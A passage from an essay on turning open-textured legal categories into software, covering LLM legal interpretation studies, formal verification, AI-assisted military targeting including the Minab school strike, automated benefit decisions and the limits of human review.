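The second step is more plausible than it may sound. Throwing a banana at a Black footballer, putting brackets around a Jewish surname and sending a funeral wreath to a refugee hostel can all be hateful, but neutral descriptions of these acts would have almost nothing in common. "Expresses hostility towards a group" could describe what they share, but it also fits a survivor's fury at the militia that killed her family, which many people would hesitate to call hateful because they think it is justified.

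Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn a word like "hateful" from a limited number of examples. If the examples had no pattern in neutral terms, nobody could learn the word from them. The pattern may be far too complicated to write down, but neither a person nor a classifier trained on labelled posts has to write it down to learn it.

McDowell's defenders can answer that children learn the word by coming to see what is bad about hateful acts, and then use this understanding to judge new cases. But language models may be less disadvantaged than the fourth step assumes. Their training text is full of people condemning, excusing and arguing about each other's remarks, so they learn from much more than neutral descriptions.

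The most important test of a classifier is how it handles new kinds of case, which an ordinary accuracy figure barely measures. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of familiar posts correctly. A new form of abuse then appears in 2% of posts, and the classifier labels only half of those correctly, no better than chance. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.1%, even though the classifier is useless against the new abuse. A better test would keep one whole kind of abuse, such as coded terms, out of the training data and measure accuracy on that kind alone. The hate speech studies mostly tested classifiers on posts from the same sources as the training posts, so they don't establish whether classifiers can handle new kinds of abuse.

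The argument applies much more to some legal categories than to others. It does not apply to a list of enlisted soldiers, and it barely applies to the question of whether an act directly caused military harm. It does apply to the category "hateful" and to tests of reasonableness.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, makes the stronger claim that putting some kinds of practical knowledge into formal terms destroys them. Li's example is an oncologist planning treatment with a 72-year-old patient whose family disagrees about how aggressive it should be. What "quality of life" means to the patient may take shape only during the conversation, so nobody could have recorded it beforehand. Similarly, a person having a care assessment may work out during the visit what kind of life they want help with. This is a good argument against a questionnaire with fixed answers, but a weaker one against a language model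 that can hold a conversation. Li claims that larger models won't help, but supports this with social theory rather than tests.

### A meaning fixed in advance

Lawyers often change what a legal word covers by arguing about a case the law's drafters never considered. Encoding the word requires choosing its meaning before such a case arises, and the system then applies that meaning automatically. Critics conclude that encoding prevents the arguments through which the meaning would have developed.

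Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, explains that a court's decision in a disputed case becomes a precedent, and that later courts resolve new disputes by comparing them with several precedents. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Caputo adds that people can agree that a decision was right while disagreeing about why. They would have to settle on a principle to write rules by hand, but not to train a classifier on the decisions.

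In *The Devil in the Detail*, Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues argue that every technique imposes its own model of law. A rule-based program requires people to agree beforehand on what the law is, while a trained program infers rules from past outcomes. Neither has an obvious way to consider the argument that those outcomes were wrong.

Programmers can update an encoding, and the philosopher John Horty has shown how to formalise the growth of precedent, in work that Heydari and Leowald use. Suppose a court decides that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride mopeds for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. The same two reasons apply to a motorised scooter, so the next court must call it a vehicle. For a child's tricycle, only recreation applies, so the court must not call it a vehicle. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has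 ranked, so the court may decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

Heydari and Leowald infer that open texture shrinks as precedents accumulate, but one of their own examples shows that a settled answer can be overturned. An American appeals court held that a dredge was not a "vessel" because an earlier decision had excluded a similar construction platform. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that it was. Software that had encoded the earlier precedent would have confidently misclassified the dredge. The law changed because a higher court was willing to hear an argument that the accepted answer was mistaken.

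Updating an encoded category works only if someone with authority hears from the people the current version treats badly. If an agency retrains a classifier on the classifier's own decisions, the old meaning will seem better supported every year.

A language model can at least read a new argument in the case where it is raised, but it also has to respond to the argument's merits. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this in an experiment with 20 models or model configurations as judges and models of differing ability as advocates. A judge that no argument could move would still be applying a fixed meaning to the legal category, while one that sided with the more skilful advocate would favour whoever could afford the better model.

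### How steadily language models interpret legal words

Some lawyers already propose "generative interpretation", which the critique *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes as asking a language model instead of a human judge to interpret a legal text. In an American insurance case, the judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means, because the dispute depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on so much everyday writing.

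*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning with 138 insurance scenarios. The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. GPT-4 answered all nine versions consistently in only five scenarios. Some versions would confuse people too, such as the one that asks whether they disagree that John is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the models were consistent only about a third of the time.

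The researchers also compared the models with people who had judged the same scenarios. With the plainest question and the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4 matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios, while a program that always answered "covered" would have matched it in 61%. One scenario was the kind of odd case a court might have to decide. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did.

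Most of these models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still did not match human judgments well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, likewise find that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. They suggest that judges should use models to generate arguments for and against a reading, and should assess those arguments themselves.

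Other results are more favourable to the models. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o imitate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. Asking for a spread of opinion avoids forcing the model to choose one answer. But "vehicle" is unusually well studied, so the result may not hold for other words. Purushothama and colleagues also cite a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. Martínez concluded that models can track popular usage at least as well as courts do.

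Even if a classifier's labels perfectly matched ordinary usage, they would settle only part of a legal question. A survey could establish that most people call an electric toy car a vehicle, but not whether a child's pleasure matters more than quiet in the park.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 questions from American appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They put each question, identically worded, to three models 20 times, with settings chosen to minimise randomness.

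| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed. All three models gave unstable answers to 24 questions, two of which were about social security. Low agreement with the courts is unsurprising, because the judges had disagreed with each other. All three models are old, and current ones may be more consistent, but open texture produces questions of this kind.

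### Reasons that a person can contest

COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, which draws on the work of legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, bases its objection on the history of printing. Printed laws reached readers far from the lawmakers, who could not control how those readers understood the text. Somebody therefore had to interpret it, others could dispute that interpretation, and an independent court had to settle the dispute. COHUBICOL calls the result text-driven law.

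The argument starts from the claim that a norm nobody can contest in court is discipline, management or administration, not law. To contest a decision, a person needs to know how the decision-maker applied the norm to the facts, so the decision-maker must give reasons. Software that applies logic or statistics produces a result but no argument for it. If that result takes legal effect automatically, the person loses the protection of being able to contest it, which is what makes the norm law.

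The claim about software is the weak point. The program for the British Nationality Act could display every rule behind its answer, and a language model can generate reasons for its output in ordinary prose. COHUBICOL objects to systems that attach legal effects automatically, not to all legal software. It favours "legal protection by design", which means building systems so that people can still challenge them.

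But a model's reasons may not explain its decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a free speech case, for example, the test was whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary. The models sometimes upheld the restriction, reasoning that it met this test, and sometimes struck it down, reasoning that it went too far. The losing side would get respectable reasons either way, but they would not explain why it lost.

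Courts take this problem seriously when a human causes it. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. A good opinion written afterward would not have made the decision less arbitrary.

Defenders of the models can point out that human judges' written reasons may also differ from what led them to a decision, and that an appeal court reviews the reasons, not the judge's psychology. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of GPT-5.4 on European human rights cases, similarly ranks appropriate reasoning above predicting the outcome, because courts derive their legitimacy from such reasoning.

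Human reasons, however, also let a claimant challenge a decision. If a judge refuses a claim because the claimant can stand for six hours, and the claimant proves that it is only two, the refusal loses its basis. An agency could check whether a model's reasons work the same way by correcting the fact and running the case again, perhaps 20 times. If the model still refuses every time, the refusal did not depend on the stated reason. There may have been other sufficient reasons, but then the claimant needed to be told what they were.

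### What formal verification can guarantee

Heydari and Leowald's 2026 proposal for formally verified law would make some reasons checkable, including those behind a deadline. Under German law, if a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on Saturday 30 January 2027, the period would end on 30 February. Because that date does not exist, the deadline moves back to 28 February, and because that is a Sunday, it then moves forward to Monday 1 March. A checker can prove that a program follows these rules for every possible date.

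One of Heydari and Leowald's open-textured examples is the US Congress's power to regulate activities that substantially affect trade between states. They list five factors for deciding whether an activity has that effect. The checker can require an answer and a written justification for each factor, in the right order. But it can't determine whether one of the factors, that the activity is "economic in nature", is met. Heydari and Leowald concede that this takes "a judgment that no formal system can supply", and that borderline cases will continue to require human judgment.

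They also admit that the formal rules may misstate the law, a problem they call the specification gap, and that they have not yet compared their design with other legal AI. They would narrow the gap by testing the program on worked examples from legal commentaries and by having lawyers review the code beside the statute. Even with the gap, they think their design is better than an ordinary language model, which can also misstate the law and may then miscalculate or invent a source.

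This is convincing for deadlines. For open-textured terms, the main benefit is that a claimant can see which step involved a judgment and challenge it. But an official may read "verified" as applying to the judgment too. Heydari and Leowald also want to train models by rewarding whatever the checker accepts. That would teach a model to cover every factor, but a badly judged answer in the correct form would get the same reward as a good one.

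### Making states specify the law of targeting

Much of the law of targeting leaves commanders to judge what is reasonable. Vestner argues that AI will make the law more definite, because software needs explicit parameters. A state that uses such software has to decide, for example, which observable acts amount to direct participation in hostilities. It will probably then apply the same definition to decisions made without AI, since using a single definition is simpler. Allies who fight together would share their definitions, which could develop into common standards. Such standards would be a real gain, given how much states disagree about direct participation.

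The argument assumes that states will write the parameters down. They must do so for a rule-based system, but a trained classifier can work without any stated definition. Lavender's training examples were reportedly chosen loosely, so it could produce exact scores for a category that nobody had clearly defined. Written parameters also do little for public debate if armies keep them secret, and Vestner accepts that states may avoid agreeing on common definitions to keep their freedom of action.

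A precise parameter can also change the law instead of clarifying it. Vestner expects software to ignore a wounded fighter's intentions or infer them from behaviour, and acknowledges that the concepts themselves will change. On the duty to take feasible precautions, Vestner suggests that a precaution might not count as feasible if it conflicts sharply with military needs and its chance of preventing civilian harm is below, for example, 20%. Under that rule, an army facing such a conflict could skip a warning with a 15% chance of saving 200 people, which would save 30 on average, while a warning with a 25% chance of saving two people would clear the threshold. But anyone who can see the threshold can criticise it in this way, and an officer's unstated sense of what is feasible is harder to criticise.

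### Cheaper and more equal decisions

In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject beforehand, but a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. Rules are therefore more economical for situations that arise often. Suppose a benefits rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but lowers the cost of deciding a claim from $250 to $50. The rule recovers its extra cost after 10,000 claims, and Social Security receives that many in less than two days.

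This calculation assumes that the rule decides claims as well as the standard would. If the rule wrongly refuses one extra claimant in 100, and each wrongful refusal does $30,000 of harm, the harm averages $300 a claim. That exceeds the $200 saving, however many claims there are. Language models may also weaken the economic case for rules. If a model could apply the standard for $60 a claim, the rule would save only $10 a claim and would need 200,000 claims to pay for itself.

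Equal treatment is a stronger argument for encoding where officials vary as much as Social Security judges do. Using one encoding for everyone would remove that variation. But if a model is sensitive to wording, two claimants with the same condition could get different results because their lawyers described it differently. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want.

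Equal treatment also assumes that the encoding records every difference that matters. The Arkansas questionnaire consistently treated a person with an amputated foot like someone with no foot problems. Suppose 100 officials and one program each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible claimants. The officials' mistakes will differ somewhat, so a claimant may succeed with a different official on appeal. The program will repeat its mistake if it also handles the appeal. But once somebody discovers that mistake, the agency can correct it for everyone at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of 100 officials.

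Finally, human officials use shortcuts too. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how police officers, teachers and welfare workers with too many cases sort people into types and handle each type by routine. The Australian planners who could not read 280-page reports had the same problem. It is unfair to compare software with an ideal judge who weighs every circumstance, because most claimants never meet such a judge.

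This argument assumes that a human routine is as hard to depart from as a program. An official who normally skims files can still stop at something strange, like the missing foot, if the agency allows it. It is unclear how often officials do this, since two of Meta's moderators read the explanation of the wampum belt artwork and still removed the post. An agency could find out by adding unusual cases with known answers to the files that its officials and its software process.

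## Which judgments must stay with humans

Software might do better than officials in a test on unusual cases with known answers. Some people would then conclude that the agency no longer needs the officials, and others that a human must still decide. The two groups may mean different things when they say that a human "must" decide.

People may argue that a judgment must stay with humans for legal, performance or legitimacy reasons. The legal reason is that the law requires a human. The performance reason is that humans do the job better, as when a nurse notices a missing foot that a questionnaire never asks about. The legitimacy reason is that a human should decide, or answer for the decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. On this view, some decisions need to be made by someone who has the authority to make them and whom others can hold responsible.

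Only the performance reason depends on how good the software currently is. Suppose examiners wrongly decide 10 of every 100 disability claims and software wrongly decides 15. The performance reason then favours the examiners, but it would favour the software if next year's version wrongly decided only 5. A statute that entitles claimants to a hearing before a judge stays in force until the legislature amends it, whatever the error rates are. The legitimacy reason does not depend on error rates either. If Congress should decide how far older workers have to adapt, a program has no authority to decide it, even if it predicts Congress's answer perfectly.

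Some legal tests depend partly on how accurately decisions are made. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether people were entitled to a hearing before Social Security stopped their disability benefits. It weighed their interest in the money, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. Similarly, if software verified targets much better than people do, the duty to take feasible precautions might require an army to use it. Better software can change what these rules require, but only because the rules refer to the risk of error.

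### What current law requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. Because it covers weapons, it has little bearing on software that only proposes targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Officials still maintain that human commanders decide on strikes (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

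Since 2021 the ICRC has called for stricter rules, including a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The rules would also limit where, when and against what other autonomous weapons operate, and require that a human be able to intervene.

States have not agreed to negotiate such a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons on 29 October 2026. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft ready by 2028. During the November conference in Geneva that was to decide on the proposal, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Ziegler (2026) reports in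 *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

Even a successful treaty might not cover decision support systems, because a human formally makes the decision. Existing law does not explicitly require a human to decide on each attack. But Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to assume that people do the planning and deciding.

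European law is more explicit about civilian decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a disability benefit. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

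An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the program proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

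"Draws strongly" is open-textured too. If officials follow a score in 97 cases out of 100, they may be signing without looking, or they may have checked each case and found the score right. The agreement rate is the same either way, but an agency could tell the difference by planting errors and counting how many the officials catch.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the Article 22 rule so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The same year, the United Kingdom passed a law that relaxed its own version of the rule but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

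For platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement at a later stage. A platform may remove a post automatically, but must tell the user whether it did. If the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The smallest companies are exempt. This is a sensible use of staff time, since staff could never read every post, but it helps only users who complain. It also would not have helped the artist whose wampum belt post Meta removed, because a human moderator rejected that appeal.

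### How well human review works

Wolf treats the operator of a targeting system as someone who catches false positives, and calls the share they catch the detection rate. The article reports no measured rate, but an army needs one to know how many mistakes remain. The earlier example of an army's list contained 27,000 members of an armed group and 9,700 civilians. The number of civilians left after review is:

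civilians remaining = 9,700 × (1 − detection rate)

If analysts catch 20% of the mistakes, 7,760 civilians stay on the list. For members to make up 90% of the list, analysts would have to catch 69% of the mistakes without wrongly rejecting any members.

Operators can look for mistakes by re-examining some of the data the software used and judging whether its proposal looks right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. They probably cannot retrace a calculation that combines many features, especially in the time available during a war. They can also check a fact the software did not use, as operators reportedly did when they checked that people on Lavender's list were men.

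Review also takes time. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 36,700 people would take about 204 hours, and spending 20 minutes on each would take about 12,200. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day would finish the short review in about four hours and the long one in about three and a half weeks. But the short review protects nobody if 20 seconds is too short to catch any errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's proposals too much. Wolf notes that because of this bias, an operator can introduce errors as well as correct them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

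| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Among radiologists reading mammograms, experience made almost no difference when the software's suggestion was right and a large difference when it was wrong. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could miss how much it relied on its senior staff. Reading mammograms differs from selecting targets or deciding benefit claims, but these radiologists had relevant training and could see the scan itself. A targeting analyst may have only the records that led the software to the wrong answer.

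Other experiments suggest over-reliance depends on the people and the task. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants, including Dutch civil servants, followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. This is some evidence against blind faith in computers, but people can defer too much to human experts as well.

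Small design choices can also affect how well people check a machine's output. In a 2025 labelling experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues with 2,784 participants, those who had to correct any AI suggestion they marked as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, perhaps because rejecting one meant extra work. A targeting or benefits system that requires a written justification for departing from a score, but only a click to accept it, creates the same incentive.

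Experimental results weaken the case for human review on grounds of performance. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, so adding a reviewer to an accurate system can make it less accurate.

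Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies, some of which forbid purely automated decisions while others protect officials' discretion or require "meaningful" human input. Green argues from the earlier evidence that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from the agencies and companies that chose them to the staff who operate them.

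Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would have a say before the agency could use it. This is a better safeguard than a human signature because it can stop a bad system before it is used. But it would be slow for a platform facing a new form of abuse, and armies would resist publishing the evidence. An agency may also have good reason to keep reviewers who miss most errors, since catching even 20% of serious mistakes may be worth the expense if nothing else catches them.

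### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a primary school in the city of Minab was bombed. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. The United States used Maven, an AI-enabled platform that runs on Palantir's software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours.

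The US military believed that the school was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, sources told Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The intelligence was out of date, so the site still had a label that the facts no longer justified. The difficulty did not come from an open-textured category, because a school in ordinary use is plainly a civilian object.

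Accounts differ on why nobody caught this. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. O'Connor cites press reports that also blame over-reliance on AI. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were at fault. It adds that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

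David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He was speaking from outside the investigation, but his view fits the Pentagon's description of how Maven works. Even if he is right that a human acted last, we still don't know what that person knew and had time to check.

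A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people presumably shared the work and could have done some of it before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. A commander who only compared a recommendation with the record behind it would have missed the mistake, because both contained it.

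Intelligence officers are expected to update and verify old targeting data with newer images or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries the same New York Times report. A source quoted by The Intercept (2026) described good practice as corroborating the intelligence and checking the target and nearby civilians as close to real time as possible. In Wolf's terms, a recent image of the playground would have been an additional feature for the human to apply.

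The disputed causes call for different remedies. If analysts trusted Maven too much, they need more time, better training and independent evidence. If commanders knew the data was stale and went ahead, giving them more discretion would not have saved the school. A program that blocked any target without a recent check might have saved it, by taking a choice away from humans. Both accounts may be true, and then the military needs both remedies.

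Humans also make such mistakes without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. The crew believed the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI makes war more dangerous for civilians, but stronger evidence that a human decision doesn't by itself show that anyone exercised judgment.

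The Yeshiva World reports that the military has since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now re-examine underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Staff also have stricter procedures for updating planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, and its warnings help only if commanders act on them.

### How the three uses differ

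Human review before a decision matters most when nobody can undo the result, while a good appeal can make up for a hasty decision that is easy to reverse.

| | Attack on a person | Removal of a post | Refusal of a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to weeks | Seconds to days | Days to months |
| Reversible? | No | Mostly, though the audience may have gone | Partly, since back pay does not undo months without income |
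| Appeal | None beforehand, at most an inquiry or compensation afterwards | To the platform, sometimes to an outside body or court | To the agency, then a judge or tribunal |

The next table lists the judgments that people most often want to reserve for humans. Some of these combine several judgments, which people want to reserve for different reasons.

| Judgment | Main reason for a human | Could better software remove that reason? |
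|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the category covers | Legitimacy and law | No |
| Choosing proxies | Performance | Largely |
| Choosing thresholds | Legitimacy | No |
| Recognising an unforeseen case | Performance | Yes |
| Making an exception | Legitimacy | No |
| Deciding in doubt | Performance on facts, legitimacy on law and on killing | Only for the facts |
| Hearing the person and giving reasons | Law and legitimacy | Partly |
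| Answering for the result | Law and legitimacy | No |

### Meanings, proxies and thresholds

Deciding what a category covers is a form of lawmaking, so the main reason to leave it to humans is authority. Voters can remove legislators, and litigants can appeal a court's reading of a statute. A language model may draft a clearer definition of "disability" than a committee, but claimants have no reason to accept it until somebody with authority adopts it. The argument is weaker for platforms, because users did not elect the executives who wrote Meta's rule.

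A sceptic may object that humans with authority often decide very little. A legislature passes a vague phrase, and an unknown contractor settles its meaning by choosing training examples. Lavender's developers reportedly made such a choice when they included civil defence workers in the training data. If the official who approves a system never learns about these choices, the approval is a formality. An agency could avoid this by showing the official a sample of cases whose labels would change under the proposed encoding. Benefit agencies could publish these samples, and armies could at least give them to their lawyers before a war.

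Software is better than people at finding which of a thousand features predict a label, so there is largely no performance reason to leave that search to humans. A person still has to judge whether a feature is acceptable, since ethnicity may predict a label but would be an indefensible reason to attack someone. Setting a threshold, unlike finding predictive features, means deciding how many people should suffer from one kind of error to spare others from the opposite kind.

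Few politicians understand precision and recall, but they can still make this choice if an expert translates the options into consequences, such as 40 eligible claimants refused or 6 ineligible ones paid. It is equally important to control later changes to the threshold, because an officer or engineer can lower it in a minute, whereas a new benefits rule takes months to write and invites public comment.

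### Unforeseen cases and exceptions

The reason to use humans to recognise what an encoding missed is almost entirely that they do it better. That reason would disappear if software detected things like the missing foot more reliably than nurses do. Software can already flag cases unlike its training data, but it may also score a new kind of case with high confidence, and then nobody will look at it.

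Random checks can find some of the cases a classifier gets wrong. If a new form of abuse makes up 2% of a platform's posts, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten examples, even if the classifier labelled them all harmless. A benefits agency can check a random sample of refused claims and reopen those it wrongly refused. An army can review past strikes but cannot undo them, so it needs a way to recognise unusual cases before it attacks.

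Even when a program can recognize that a rule should not be applied, somebody needs the authority to make an exception. The passenger who nods off at the station clearly falls under the ban on sleeping, and a program could notice that removing the passenger serves no purpose. Australian planners will lack the authority to make an exception when a computed budget looks too low. Where the law grants that authority, a human who uses it can defend the exception to others.

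Discretion also harms people, since officials may make exceptions for claimants who are articulate, have a lawyer or resemble the officials themselves. Consistency was a good reason for encoding the category. One way to reduce the danger is to let humans override the software only in favor of the person affected. The law of war never obliges an army to attack a particular person, so an officer can always spare someone the software proposes as a target, but no officer can create an exception that permits an attack on a protected civilian. Prosecutors in many countries can likewise drop a case that fits the statute. In benefits, such exceptions cost money, and granting them unequally is still unfair to claimants who don't receive them. Recording each exception would help, since an agency that keeps making the same one should change the rule.

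### Doubt, hearings and reasons

Once someone has decided how serious each kind of error is, software with calibrated scores can often handle doubt about the facts better than a person can. It can also work out whether a further check is worth the delay. Whoever has authority to interpret the law must resolve doubt about what it means. A platform or agency can hold a case while it waits for an answer, but armies need to settle as many of these questions as possible in advance because a soldier under fire cannot wait.

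A further legitimacy argument applies to killing. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful executions, argued in 2013 that a human should decide to use lethal force and bear the weight of each death, which a machine cannot do. This argument does not depend on error rates, and many people who accept accurate software for benefits decisions still find it persuasive for decisions to kill.

Heyns's argument that a human should think about each decision to kill may require accepting more civilian deaths. If a machine wrongly killed 50 civilians where human decision-makers would wrongly kill 100, keeping the humans would mean 50 more deaths, and the victims might not care who had thought about them. No evidence currently shows that any army has such a machine. If one existed, defenders of human control would have to argue that the decision's moral seriousness justifies those deaths, or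 that humans would restrain the number of attacks overall. Heyns's argument also rules out having a human approve strikes too quickly to think about any of them. It is weaker for defences against incoming missiles, which warships have let fire automatically for decades, because the target is an object and waiting for a person could kill the crew.

The person affected can be heard only in some settings. A user can explain a post and a disability claimant can describe what happens after an hour of standing, but a target cannot reply to an attack. Article 22 and the Digital Services Act both protect the chance to be heard. American law is less uniform. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability benefits before giving the recipient a full hearing, partly because it thought these decisions depended more on medical reports than on a witness's credibility.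 That reasoning fits poorly with claims based on pain or panic disorder.

A language model might take in a claimant's evidence better than an official, because it can read all of a 280-page report and take a statement at midnight in the claimant's own language. If claimants wanted only that, the argument that a human does the job better could soon disappear. But a hearing also has to be able to change the result, and the reasons have to give the claimant something to contest. An official who listens kindly but cannot change the claimant's budget does not provide such a hearing, and a model that can change it provides part of one. The remaining reason for a human is that some people want a fellow citizen, who could one day be in their position, to tell them why they lost.

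### Answering for the result

Software cannot be imprisoned, made to pay compensation or forced to resign, which is a reason to keep humans responsible for a system. That responsibility does not require a human to approve each output. A minister can answer for an automated benefits system, just as a factory owner can answer for a machine that injured someone while nobody was operating it.

Institutions can also be held responsible when no individual is. Under the law of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it owes reparation for an unlawful strike even if no officer committed a crime. This may be fairer than blaming the last person to approve the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

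Institutional responsibility works only if the institution investigates and reports what it finds. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the Minab strike, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Cohen's sources said that commanders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the strike. A US official replied that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace that review. Investigators submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them, and the official said the delay was because the failures needed further examination.

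Withholding the findings also leaves the legal questions open. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. EconoTimes reports that a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An honest mistake is not normally enough for that crime, so the answer depends largely on what the people who approved the attack knew about the warnings. If a human did make the final decision, that person and the commanders who set the pace could explain it.

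Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who or what made the decision. Without that check, an army cannot learn its operators' detection rate or whether its software makes strikes more accurate. Platforms and benefit agencies learn of some of their mistakes through appeals, but people killed in a strike cannot appeal, so an army has to look for its mistakes itself.
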